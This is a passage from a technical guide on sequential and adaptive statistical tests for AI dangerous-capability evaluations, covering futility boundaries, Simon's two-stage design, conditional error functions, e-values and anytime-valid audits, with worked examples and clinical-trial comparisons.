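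The method saved less when two models had similar scores. It usually saved at least 60% when the scores differed by more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed every question. The comparisons did not include a correction for testing many pairs.

The 80% saving doesn't apply to an evaluation with rare successes. Even after that saving, each model answered about 2,900 questions, far more than the number of attempts most cyberattack evaluations can run. The method also assumes that the statistic is approximately normal. If the first 27 attempts all fail, an ordinary normal interval has zero width at 0% and would meet any tolerance. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 27 attempts 5.8% of the time.

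### Counting attempts in launch order

As with Wald's test, the evaluator has to count parallel attempts in the order they started, because successes often finish first. When McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether its answers were correct, a run ended at the first correct answer, while an unsuccessful run could continue to the token cap. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tested 13 model configurations on hacking exercises, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit. In *CyberGym* (2025), most successes came between steps 20 and 80, while nearly half of all runs ended without success near the 100-step limit.

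Suppose an evaluator launches all twenty attempts of the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan at once and takes the first ten results to arrive as the first batch. If every success finishes before any failure, that batch includes the successes from all twenty attempts, up to ten. The probability of a false alarm then rises from 4.8% to 23%, which is the chance that a model with a 30% success rate gets at least eight successes in twenty attempts.

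If the evaluator numbers attempts in launch order, the first look in the running example covers attempts 1 to 27 and happens once all of them have finished, even if attempt 40 has already succeeded. If a server fault interrupts an attempt, its replacement keeps the same number. The evaluator must decide whether to replace an attempt by a rule set beforehand, not by how well the model was doing.

Machines can sit idle while the evaluator waits for the slowest attempt in a batch. Starting the next batch early keeps them busy but may waste tokens if the first batch settles the verdict. The 3, 3, 3 plan doesn't require waiting, because a third success among the 81 planned attempts means "present" in whatever order the results arrive. With a threshold of two for the first 27 attempts, the order matters. If the evaluator launched all 81 at once and the successes finished first, the false alarm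 rate would reach 19%.

Failed runs often take longer than successful ones, but not always. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 13% to 83% longer on average, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for each of 19 coding agents across many tasks. When different agents attempted the same task, however, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0, against 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones). None of these comparisons repeats one model on one task, as a capability evaluation does. Checking runs in launch order is safe whether failures tend to finish first or last, and if they finish first, it also protects against a premature verdict of "absent".

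### Adding budget after the last look

Suppose the running example ends with two successes in 81 attempts, and someone offers to pay for another 27. It is tempting to run them and declare the capability present if a third success appears. But a spending function reaches its full value at the planned maximum and stays there, so no allowance remains for another look. The false-alarm probability becomes

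0.0480 + 0.1465 × 0.2377 = 8.3%

The first term is the original plan's false-alarm probability. The second is the chance of exactly two successes in 81 attempts followed by at least one in the next 27.

The extra attempts also reduce the chance of a miss from 0.98% to 0.24%. An evaluator who considers misses much worse than false alarms might reasonably prefer this rule, but should choose it beforehand and report a false-alarm probability of 8.3%. Choosing it only after seeing two successes, and still reporting 5%, is misleading.

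If more budget might become available, the evaluator can plan for it from the start. With a maximum of 108 attempts and looks every 27, the Pocock-type function gives boundaries of 3, 3, 4 and 4 successes. False alarms fall to 3.2% and misses to 0.38%. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the average number of attempts barely changes, from 42 to 43. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the average rises from 80 to 107, so most of the extra compute goes to confirming that the capability is absent.

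This plan still commits the evaluator to running the last batch if the first three do not settle the verdict. Combination tests allow the size of a later batch to depend on earlier results, provided the evaluator chooses the formula for combining the batches' results in advance.

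## Stopping early because success looks unlikely: futility boundaries

The 3, 3, 3 plan saves almost no attempts when the model lacks the capability, because only successes can end it early. A futility boundary also lets the evaluator stop after repeated failures, once a finding of "present" has become unlikely. In the running example, the evaluator might stop if the first 44 attempts all fail. A model with a 1% success rate fails all 44 attempts 64% of the time, and each such stop saves 37 attempts, or up to 3.7 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt.

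### Why a wrong stop costs more here

According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good futility boundary is likely to stop a trial when the treatment doesn't work and unlikely to stop it when the treatment does. Wrongly stopping a trial may deprive patients of a useful drug. Trial designers typically accept a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect, but guard more strictly against approving a useless drug.

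In a dangerous capability evaluation, a wrong futility stop is a miss, which the running example permits only 1% of the time. The futility boundaries customary in drug trials can therefore be much too lax. Even for trials, *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (2026) found that the most efficient designs use little of the permitted miss probability at early looks. Stopping a trial for futility gives up the chance of finding a real effect, unlike stopping early for success, which gives the sponsor the answer it wanted.

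A model with a 10% success rate has a 5.8% chance of failing 27 times in a row. Declaring "absent" after 27 straight failures would by itself miss such a model nearly six times as often as permitted.

Stopping at 0 of 44 looks safe by comparison, because such a model fails 44 times in a row only 0.97% of the time. But the full plan already misses 0.98% of models at that rate. Of the models that fail the first 44 attempts, 73% would have succeeded at least three times in the remaining 37. The total miss probability is therefore

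0.0098 + 0.0097 × 0.73 = 1.7%

Stopping for futility adds no misses if sampling stops only once a "present" verdict has become impossible. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (2023) applies this rule to a trial that needs six responses among 22 patients, so the trial can stop once 17 patients have failed to respond. In the running example, a third success becomes impossible only after 79 failures, so the rule saves at most two attempts.

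### Spending the permitted misses

A beta-spending function, g(t), works like an alpha-spending function but divides the permitted miss probability among the looks. At each look, the evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at the dangerous rate and chooses the highest futility boundary that keeps the total chance of a miss so far within g(t). An evaluation that has already stopped with "present" can't add to that total.

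One common family of functions is

g(t) = β · (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

where a lower γ saves more of the allowance for later looks. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, compared values of γ for a trial with four looks and a 15% chance of a miss. With γ = −4, the trial could stop at the first look only if patients on the new treatment were doing clearly worse than the others. With γ = 2, it could stop even if they were doing slightly better, but it needed a sample about 34% larger to keep the same chance of a miss.

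The depression trial that held its planned look at 59 of 134 patients had a beta-spending function as well as an alpha-spending one. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* reports that the trial allowed a 17% chance of missing a real effect overall, with 3.9 percentage points of that allotted to this look. The boundary required stopping if the p-value was above 0.59, and the trial ended because the p-value was 0.77.

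With a limit of 1% on the chance of a miss, no spending function allows a stop after 0 successes in 27 attempts, since that stop alone would exceed the limit. Stopping after 0 successes in 54 attempts uses 0.34%. The function with γ = −4 permits only 0.25% by then, so the evaluator must continue, but the function with γ = −2 permits 0.44% and allows the stop. Adding this stop to the 81-attempt plan would raise the total chance of a miss to 1.16%, so the evaluator would also have to change the rest of the plan.

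### Conditional power and the assumed success rate

Conditional power is the probability that the evaluation will end with "present", given the results so far and an assumed success rate for the remaining attempts. In a coin-tossing example from Penn State's *Lesson 9*, a test for bias towards heads needs 272 heads in 500 tosses. After 200 heads in 400 tosses, it needs 72 more from the last 100. Even if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the conditional power is only 0.7%.

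In the running example, an evaluator who has seen 27 straight failures needs three successes in the remaining 54 attempts. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed rate:

| Assumed success rate | Probability of at least 3 successes in 54 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% (dangerous rate) | 92% |
| 1% (tolerable rate) | 1.7% |
| 0% (observed rate) | 0% |

A common guideline in trials is to consider stopping when conditional power falls below 20%. An evaluator who calculates conditional power from the observed success rate would stop after 27 failures, and would have stopped after the first. An evaluator who uses the dangerous rate would continue, because further sampling would still probably catch a dangerous model. The observed rate is a poor basis for the calculation because using it assumes that the early failures reflect the model's ability and not bad luck.

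Suppose the evaluator calculates conditional power at the observed rate after 27 and 54 attempts, and declares "absent" if it is below 20%. The evaluation then stops if there are 0 successes in 27 attempts or 1 in 54, and the chance of a miss rises from 0.98% to 7.1%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues found the same problem in trials. Applying this rule at six equally spaced looks raised the chance of missing a real effect from the planned 10% to 30.6%.

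They also describe a trial in which such a stop may have been wrong. LUME-Lung 2 tested the drug nintedanib in patients with lung cancer. In March 2011, about halfway through, conditional power was 10% at the observed effect, though it would have been 62% at the effect the trial was designed to detect. The monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. When the researchers analysed the data the following year, the drug had a statistically significant benefit. The case is not clear evidence against the rule, because the early analysis used the investigators' own judgements of whether the cancer had progressed and the final one used a central review. Chance and imbalances between the groups may also have contributed.

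Calculating conditional power at the dangerous rate limits how much futility stops can raise the chance of missing a dangerous model. If the evaluator stops only when conditional power at that rate is at most Γ, at least a fraction 1 − Γ of the dangerous models that are stopped would have ended with "absent" anyway. The total chance of a miss is therefore at most β/(1 − Γ), where β is the chance without futility stops, however often the evaluator checks the results. For the 81-attempt plan with Γ = 20%, the limit is 0.98%/0.8 = 1.23%.

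The drawback is that the evaluation rarely stops early. Even after 54 failures, conditional power at the dangerous rate is 52%. It falls below 20% only after 66 attempts with no successes, 73 attempts with one success, or 79 attempts with two. Stopping at those points raises the chance of a miss to 1.21%.

Reverse conditional power doesn't require assuming a success rate. It is the probability of early results at least this bad in an evaluation that ends with just enough successes to conclude "present". If exactly three of 81 attempts succeed, any three are equally likely to be the successes. The probability that none is among the first 27 is C(54, 3)/C(81, 3) = 29%, so 27 straight failures are not unusual. The probability is 9.1% for the first 44 and 2.4% for the first 57. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or below, which here means after 57 straight failures. Adding this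 one stopping point to the plan would raise the chance of a miss to 1.09%.

### Averaging over possible success rates

Predictive probability, also called predictive power, is a Bayesian average of conditional power over the possible success rates. It weights each rate by its probability given the prior and the results so far.

After 27 failures, an evaluator whose prior makes every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely gets a predictive probability of 28%, while one whose prior gives even odds to rates of 1% and 10% gets 8%. If both stop when the predictive probability is below 20%, the first continues and the second stops on the same results. Predictive probability is less erratic than conditional power at the observed rate, but an evaluator can still choose a convenient prior, just as in the cost calculation.

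A low predictive probability also doesn't show that the capability is absent. The evaluator with even starting odds still puts a 7% probability on the dangerous rate, which is far too high for a verdict of "absent" if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues distinguish whether a trial is likely to end without a positive result from whether that result would be informative. In one COVID-19 trial, only five of the first 558 patients had any of the outcomes the researchers were counting. The researchers stopped because the trial could no longer give a reliable answer, not because they had found that the treatments didn't work. An evaluator whose attempts keep failing because of a broken server should likewise stop without giving a verdict.

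### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A futility stop also prevents some false alarms, because a model that fails at first might otherwise succeed three times later by luck. In the 81-attempt plan, stopping after 0 successes in 44 attempts lowers the false-alarm probability from 4.8% to 4.4%. The designer can ignore this reduction or use it to loosen the criterion for declaring the capability "present".

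With a non-binding boundary, the designer sets the threshold for "present" as if the futility stop didn't exist, so the false-alarm limit holds even if the evaluator continues past the boundary. With a binding boundary, the designer relies on the stop to prevent some false alarms, so the limit holds only if the evaluator always obeys it. Both kinds protect against misses in the same way, provided the designer includes the futility stops when calculating the miss probability, and continuing past the boundary can only reduce misses.

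If a trial reaches a binding futility boundary and continues, the US drug regulator, the FDA, will probably treat the trial as having failed to show that the drug works, whatever the final result. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop often depends on more than the main result.

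Non-binding boundaries suit danger evaluations even better, since an evaluator who doubts a run of failures should be free to keep testing. But the evaluator is free only to continue past the boundary. Declaring the capability absent before reaching it adds misses that the design hasn't allowed for.

### Paying for the stop with a larger maximum

The evaluator can offset the misses from a futility stop by allowing more attempts in the evaluations that continue, as clinical trial designers routinely do. In an example from *Efficient use of interims* (Rufibach and Wolbers, 2023), a trial without early looks needs 380 events, such as deaths. Adding an early stop for success raises the maximum to 385, and also adding a futility stop raises it to 401 if the futility stop is binding or 408 if it is non-binding.

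The maximum sample size can increase much more when a design makes stopping easy. In the *gsDesign Technical Manual*, Anderson redesigned a heart-drug trial to spend both error allowances equally over four looks. The maximum rose from 1,372 patients to 1,786, but the average would be 770 if the drug did nothing and 1,054 if it worked as hoped.

The next table gives exact results for four plans in the running example. The false-alarm rates are for an evaluator who ignores the futility stop, and the averages are for an evaluation that runs to its maximum unless it stops for futility.

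| Declare "absent" early at | Maximum attempts | Successes needed for "present" | False alarm | Miss | Average attempts at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 81 | 3 | 4.8% | 0.98% | 81 |
| 0 of 44 | 81 | 3 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 57 |
| 0 of 44 | 135 | 4 | 4.7% | just under 1% | 77 |
| 0 of 59 | 82 | 3 | 4.9% | 0.99% | 69 |

Raising the maximum to 135 attempts makes it acceptable to stop after 44 straight failures, but removes most of the saving. That stop uses 0.97 percentage points of the 1% allowance for misses, leaving almost none for the rest of the plan. Waiting until 59 straight failures uses only 0.20 points, and adding one attempt to the end of the plan is enough to bring the total back within 1%.

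Checking for futility more often saves more attempts. Wald's lower boundary is also a futility boundary, and it is checked after every attempt. The version with a maximum of 121 attempts averages 61 attempts when the success rate is 1%, and it keeps both limits. Stopping after 0 successes in 59 attempts is better when the evaluator runs attempts in batches or can't reserve compute for 121.

### Simon's two-stage design

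Cancer researchers often use a simple version of this plan, Simon's two-stage design, for early trials of a single treatment. The design has four numbers, written r₁/n₁, r/n. Researchers treat n₁ patients and stop for futility if at most r₁ respond. Otherwise they continue to a total of n patients and call the treatment promising if more than r of them respond.

*Minimax and admissible adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* gives an example from a trial in urothelial cancer, where a response rate of 35% was unacceptable and the target was 50%. The design, 10/31, 21/49, would stop the trial if 10 or fewer of the first 31 patients responded. A treatment with a 50% response rate would fail at this stage 3.5% of the time, which was acceptable because the researchers allowed a 20% overall chance of missing such a treatment.

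Many designs can meet the same error limits. Simon's "optimal" design has the lowest average number of patients when the treatment is no good, and his "minimax" design has the lowest maximum. For the running example, these are:

| Design | Plan | Average attempts at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0/55, 2/83 | 67 |
| Minimax | 0/67, 2/81 | 74 |

Both designs keep the chance of a miss below 1%. The minimax design adds a futility stop to the original plan without requiring extra attempts, because the original plan's chance of a miss, 0.98%, is just low enough to allow a stop after 67 failures.

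Simon's method treats the futility stop as binding. In the optimal design, the false-alarm probability is 4.9% if the evaluator always stops after 55 failures, but 5.1% if the evaluator sometimes continues. The non-binding plan in the earlier table, which is 0/59, 2/82 in Simon's notation, avoids this problem but takes about two more attempts on average.

*Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* warns that the optimal design may stop too many effective treatments at the first stage, because it favours a short first stage that often ends the trial. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains that Simon's design also has no early stop for success. An evaluator can add a stop at the third success without changing either error rate, provided the third success comes after the first stage or the futility rule stops sampling only when there are zero successes, as it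 does here.

### When to use a futility stop

The main argument for futility stopping is that the compute may be more useful elsewhere. *Are We Testing Too Much?* presents this as the biggest advantage of sequential methods, which direct effort to where it can still change the result. If an evaluator tests ten tasks and the model succeeds 1% of the time on each, stopping after 0 successes in 59 attempts saves about 117 attempts compared with ten fixed plans. Those attempts could be used for another 81-attempt evaluation, or for a task where the success rate seems close to the dangerous rate. Stopping after 0 successes in 44 attempts without raising the maximum would save about 238, but would lead to more misses.

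A futility look saves little if most of the compute is already used. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) notes that by the time of such a look, a trial may have recruited most of its patients and paid most of its costs. An evaluator who launches all 81 attempts at once has the same problem.

That guide also warns that a strict rule may stop a trial before a slow-acting treatment has had time to work. Elicitation creates a similar risk, because testers often find better prompts and tools as they go. The 1% limit on misses covers bad luck under the current setup, but not a flaw in the setup that makes every attempt fail.

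AI agents can also give up too soon. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents trying to exploit software vulnerabilities sometimes judged a capability impossible and then achieved it later in the same run. Agents restarted from a summary of their earlier work tended to stop sooner if the summary contained such a judgement. These findings concern decisions within a run, but an agent setup that encourages giving up could affect all 44 or 59 attempts in the same way.

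A sensible default is to calculate every futility boundary using the dangerous success rate rather than the observed one, and to include early stops in the total chance of a miss. In the running example, this means stopping after 59 attempts with no successes, with a maximum of 82 attempts. An evaluator who runs out of budget sooner can still stop, but should report "not ruled out". After 27 failures, for instance, a success rate as high as 15% is still plausible at 99% confidence.

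If more elicitation is planned, even a verdict reached at a valid boundary should be provisional. The evaluator should start a fresh count with the new setup, because failures under the old setup are weak evidence about the new one. Suppose better tools raise the success rate from 1% to 10% after 44 attempts, and the evaluator uses them for the remaining 37 but keeps the earlier results. The 81-attempt plan would then miss the capability 20% of the time. A fresh count brings the chance of a miss back below 1%, but it also creates a second opportunity for a false alarm on a harmless model, so the evaluator should account for both rounds when setting the false-alarm limit.

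## Changing the evaluation while it runs: adaptive designs and anytime-valid tests

Evaluators often change an evaluation partway through, such as by rewriting a prompt after reading failed attempts, giving the model a better tool, or moving attempts to a task where it nearly succeeded. A changed setup has its own success rate, so the combined results no longer follow the single binomial distribution that every plan so far has assumed. The error limits still hold after some changes, but for others the evaluator needs an adaptive design or an anytime-valid test.

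### Changes that ordinary boundaries tolerate

Suppose the evaluator in the running example rewrites the prompt several times but counts all 81 attempts towards the same threshold of three successes. If the model's success rate is at most 1% with every prompt, each attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before it. Three successes are then no more likely than under the original plan, so the false-alarm limit still holds. The limit on misses no longer holds, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time only with the last prompt makes few of its attempts with that prompt.

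A new tool can also raise the rate of lucky successes. If the tool tries common passwords automatically, a model that can't carry out the attack might still get in on 3% of attempts, and the 81-attempt plan would then return "present" 44% of the time. The evaluator has to set a new tolerable rate for that tool and restart the count.

Changing the number of attempts because of the results is riskier. The FDA draft guideline warns that adjusting a trial's sample size to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive probability if the analysis ignores the adjustment. Restarting the count does similar damage. Suppose the evaluator restarts whenever the first 27 attempts all fail, by rewriting the prompt, discarding the failures and running a new 81-attempt plan. Otherwise they finish the original plan. If the success rate is 1% throughout, the false-alarm probability is

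0.7623 × 0.0480 + 0.2079 × 0.1018 + 0.0273 × 0.4188 + 0.0024 = 7.2%

The first term covers the evaluations that restart. The other terms cover the evaluations with one, two, and three or more successes in the first 27 attempts.

The guideline counts a trial as adaptive only if the investigators planned the possible changes before it began. It still recommends statistical methods that stay valid when investigators depart from their planned rule, for example because the dose they meant to choose turns out to have a safety problem. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on adaptive trial designs* reports that the FDA's 2019 guidance made a similar request of companies that wanted the freedom to depart from their planned rule.

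### Redesigning the remaining attempts

A conditional error function provides this flexibility. It gives the probability that the original plan will end in a false alarm, given the results so far. For the 81-attempt plan after 27 attempts, the values are:

| Successes so far | Probability at a 1% success rate | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 41.9% |
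| 3 or more | 0.24% | 100% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 4.8%, which is the original plan's false-alarm probability. The evaluator can therefore replace the remaining 54 attempts with any new test whose false-alarm probability is no higher than the conditional error for the count they have reached. The new test can use a different prompt, threshold or number of attempts. The evaluator can design it after seeing the first 27 results but must fix it before running any new attempts.

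This corrects the invalid restart. After 27 failures, the false-alarm allowance for the new prompt is 1.7% instead of 5%. A test that requires four successes in 97 fresh attempts has a false-alarm rate of 1.66%, which is within the allowance. It misses a model with a 10% success rate 0.99% of the time. The valid restart takes 16 more attempts than the invalid one.

The same method allows sample-size re-estimation, using early results to decide how much more data to collect. Suppose the first 27 attempts include one success. The original plan then requires two more successes in the remaining 54 attempts, and a model with a 10% success rate would fall short 2.4% of the time. If extra compute is available, the evaluator can instead run 111 more attempts and require three more successes. The false-alarm probability of this test is 10.1%, just within the allowance, and the chance of falling short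 drops to 0.07%.

### Combining p-values from separate batches

A combination test computes a p-value from each batch separately and merges them with a formula fixed in advance. The size and setup of the second batch can depend on the first, provided its p-value comes only from new attempts. Brannath and Fischer give Fisher's product test as an example. With two batches and no other early stopping rule, it declares the capability present if the product of the p-values is at most c, where

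c · (1 − ln c) = 0.05, so c = 0.0087

The left-hand side is the probability that two independent p-values, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, have a product of c or less.

Fisher's test works poorly when successes are rare. One success in 27 attempts gives a p-value of 23.8%, so the second batch needs a p-value of 0.0087/0.238 = 3.7% or lower. The conditional error function allowed 10.2% after the same result. With no early successes, the limits are 0.87% for Fisher's test and 1.7% for the conditional error function. Because the p-value of a small count can take only a few widely spaced values, Fisher's test uses at most half of the 5% allowance. The test is better suited to average scores or large batches.

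### Betting against a hypothesis

An evaluator who uses a conditional error function still needs an original plan with a maximum number of attempts, but e-values remove that requirement. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, and it is easiest to understand as the outcome of a bet.

Suppose the evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 1%. They stake everything on each attempt. A success multiplies their money by 10, and a failure multiplies it by 10/11. If the success rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

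0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1

The game is fair at 1% and loses money on average at lower rates, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis. The multipliers are those of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, so the likelihood ratio in the running example is itself an e-value. If the true rate is 10%, these multipliers also make the expected logarithm of the money grow fastest, and the money typically doubles about every five attempts.

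The evaluator declares the capability present when the money reaches $20. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the game lasts.

To prove it, suppose the evaluator stops betting on reaching $20 and keeps the money. Pick any number of attempts, N. No bet has a positive expected gain, whatever the earlier results, so the expected amount after N attempts is at most the original $1. The amount is never negative, and it is at least $20 in every evaluation that reached the target. Therefore

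20 × P(reaching $20 within N attempts) ≤ expected amount ≤ 1

Dividing by 20 gives a probability of at most 5%. The limit is the same for every N, so it holds even if the evaluator never has to stop.

The proof requires only that each bet be fair or unfavourable given everything that came before. The evaluator can therefore change the prompt, the task or the size of the bet between attempts, as long as they make each change before seeing the next result and the success rate under the hypothesis is still at most 1%.

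To support a verdict of "absent", the evaluator can bet in the other direction, against the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 10%. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. This game is fair at a 10% rate, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. To limit the chance of a miss to 1%, the evaluator concludes "absent" only if the money reaches $100. Starting from $1, 49 straight failures are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107.

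With these bets, an evaluator can continue an inconclusive evaluation. After two successes in 81 attempts, the fixed plan ends with "absent", and adding attempts afterwards breaks its false-alarm limit. In the betting version, the same results leave about $0.05 in the bet for "present" and $18.60 in the bet for "absent". Neither bet has reached its target, so the evaluator can stop there with "not ruled out" or continue whenever more compute becomes available. Another 18 failures would make the verdict "absent".

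### What anytime validity costs

The main drawback is that late successes count for less. If the third success comes on attempt 60, an evaluator following the fixed plan declares the capability present, but the bet has reached only $4.40. When the success rate is 10%, the bet fails to reach $20 within 81 attempts 4.5% of the time, whereas the fixed plan misses the capability 0.98% of the time. To lower the bet's miss rate to 1%, the evaluator must be prepared to run 123 attempts, though 85% of evaluations at the same 10% success rate reach $20 by attempt 44.

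At a 10% success rate, the bet takes about as long on average to reach $20 as Wald's test takes to finish. Other e-values may take much longer, because a valid e-value can grow very slowly or not at all. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, find no general growth rate for e-values that aren't likelihood ratios.

An evaluator who is uncertain about the true success rate needs more attempts. The evaluator could split the initial dollar equally among bets designed for success rates of 3%, 10% and 30%. If the true rate is 10%, the bet designed for it may have to grow to 60 times its stake by itself, which takes about eight more attempts.

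A confidence sequence extends the bet from two success rates to all of them. The evaluator bets against every possible rate at once and keeps the rates against which the money has stayed below $20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped, so the interval is valid at every look. If the bets spread their stakes evenly over all possible alternatives, 49 straight failures give a range of 0% to 13.1%, which is wider than the standard exact interval of 0% to 7.3%. The earlier bet excluded 10% because it put its whole stake on a rate of 1%, but the confidence sequence still includes 10%.

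Anytime-valid tests can also fail if their assumptions are wrong. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models on fixed sets of questions. Methods that treated questions as independent and interchangeable could falsely report that one model was better, either because the models had different strengths or because answers within a dialogue depended on one another. To address this, they group dependent results into blocks and bet on the blocks. They also warn that different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache or the state of a provider's system.

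### Two methods that turn out to be equivalent

Brannath and Fischer proved in 2026 that confirmatory adaptive designs and tests based on sequential e-values are formally equivalent. Statisticians had developed the two largely separately, adaptive designs for drug trials more than 30 years ago and e-values mostly in recent years.

Dividing a conditional error by alpha converts it into an e-value. In the table above, the conditional errors for 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in 27 attempts become $0.34, $2.04, $8.40 and $20. The replacement test is then an all-or-nothing bet that raises the total to $20 if it finds the capability and reduces it to zero otherwise. Betting this way lets a classical design use more of the permitted false-alarm probability, but leaves nothing to bet with if the test ends without a finding.

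The conversion also works in reverse, which is useful when a budget is running out. After two successes in 27 attempts, the ordinary bet is worth $9.23. Multiplying by 5% gives a conditional error of 46%, so the evaluator can finish with any test whose false-alarm probability is at most 46%. One such test runs up to 61 more attempts and declares "present" after a single success. The original bet would have required a third success within the next 17 attempts. If all 61 attempts fail, the evaluator can no longer declare "present".

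### Searching for a weakness

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to decide when a search for an AI system's weaknesses can stop. Auditors often check only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last. They look for a failure mode, which the paper defines as a group that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the evaluator would instead look for a prompt or toolset that makes the success rate too high.

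Zhou and colleagues test two hypotheses at once. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the audit has found a weakness. The auditor's hypothesis is that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the search selects will be a failure mode. Rejecting that hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% allowance without a correction. But both can be false if a failure mode exists and the search never settles on it. Exactly one must be true, making them complements, only if the search is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the search eventually concentrates on groups with accuracy below the threshold. Passing the audit then means that no failure mode exists, but only in the limit as m grows.

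The study also proves that no anytime-valid test can usefully pass a system before case m. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a weakness may have the same results as one who never will, so any test that passed the second auditor's system early would pass the first's equally often. A test can still fail a system at any time.

If the auditor bets all the money on the first few groups, early mistakes may leave too little to profit from a later discovery. One version of the method therefore divides the stake among all possible starting points. It also adjusts each bet to the failure rate the auditor expects from earlier results.

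Zhou and colleagues first simulated a system answering 448 graduate-level science questions, with a required accuracy of 85%. They gave it either no weakness or a weakness in chemistry, which ranged from large (25% to 40% accuracy) to small (60% to 77%). The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and retrained them after each answer. They ran 100 audits per setting, each with m set to 40 and a limit of 250 questions.

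Among the adaptive methods, the version that divided its stake and adjusted its bets detected weaknesses most often. An auditor who was told where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. Auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance did much worse, often passing systems that had a weakness. When there was no weakness, every method passed the system at a high rate, but the better searches needed more questions to do so. Changing m to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

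The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. Experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories and fell below the chosen threshold of 83% in 11 of them. Over 40 audits of up to 400 cases, the same version of the method again detected failure most often, except for an auditor that already knew which categories were weak. The auditor sampled weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84).

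Passing a weak search is therefore very little evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding the prompt that brings out the capability, and testing that prompt then has a 1% chance of missing it. The total chance of a miss is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 40.6%, and more attempts with the chosen prompt can lower it by at most 0.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's strength to future work, so the search's chance of success is usually unknown. An evaluator can roughly estimate it by running the search on a model already known to have the capability.

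Searching for a dangerous capability may also be harder than searching for a failure mode. The experiments looked for weaknesses covering at least 5% of inputs, which random sampling will eventually find, but an attacker needs only one effective prompt, however unusual.

### Retesting the winning prompt

Trying many prompts gives a harmless model more chances to succeed by luck. For a prompt chosen in advance, a single success in five attempts would justify a verdict of "present", with a false-alarm probability of 4.9%. If the evaluator tries 20 prompts five times each and applies this rule to the best one, the false-alarm probability rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

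The simplest remedy is to choose the winning prompt, discard its results and test it again on fresh attempts. The 81-attempt plan then keeps its false-alarm probability of 4.8%, whether the evaluator tried two prompts or 2,000, because the luck that helped a prompt win doesn't affect the new attempts. The retest should also use a new password and a freshly built network, in case the prompt includes something its author learned from the old ones. Drug trials sometimes do the same when they pick one of two doses and then confirm that it works. The FDA guideline warns that this shouldn't replace a proper earlier study of doses, and a prompt search should likewise come before the main evaluation.

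With e-values, the evaluator can instead keep the search results. The evaluator places a separate bet on each prompt and averages the e-values, which Brannath and Fischer note is valid however the results are related. With 20 prompts, one prompt can bring the average to $20 by itself if its bet reaches $400. At a 10% success rate, going from $20 to $400 takes about 21 more attempts, close to the average of about 26 for a separate sequential retest.

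A retest prevents false alarms, but it can't recover a good prompt that the search rejected. A prompt with a 10% success rate fails five times in a row 59% of the time. When full successes are this rare, it's probably better to choose the prompt by the number of steps completed.

Trying more prompts strengthens a verdict of "absent". If 20 prompts each fail 49 times, for a total of 980 attempts, the evaluator can rule out a 10% success rate for each prompt without a correction, for the same reason as with several tasks. Spreading only 49 failures across the 20 prompts gives much weaker evidence. The bet still reaches $100, but this shows only that the success rate was below 10% on at least one attempt. A prompt with a 10% success rate would fail two attempts in a row 81% of the time.

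If 980 attempts are too many, the evaluator can first use a little compute to search for the strongest prompt, then run 49 attempts with it. The verdict then depends on the quality of the search, so the evaluator should list the prompts and tools tried.

### Choosing questions from earlier models' results

Some recent methods use earlier models' results to choose questions for a new one. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes a method that predicts the new model's chance of answering each question correctly and updates the predictions after every answer. It is more likely to choose the questions expected to narrow a confidence sequence for the average score fastest. Wrong predictions slow the method down, but the confidence sequence remains valid because the calculation accounts for each question's chance of being chosen.

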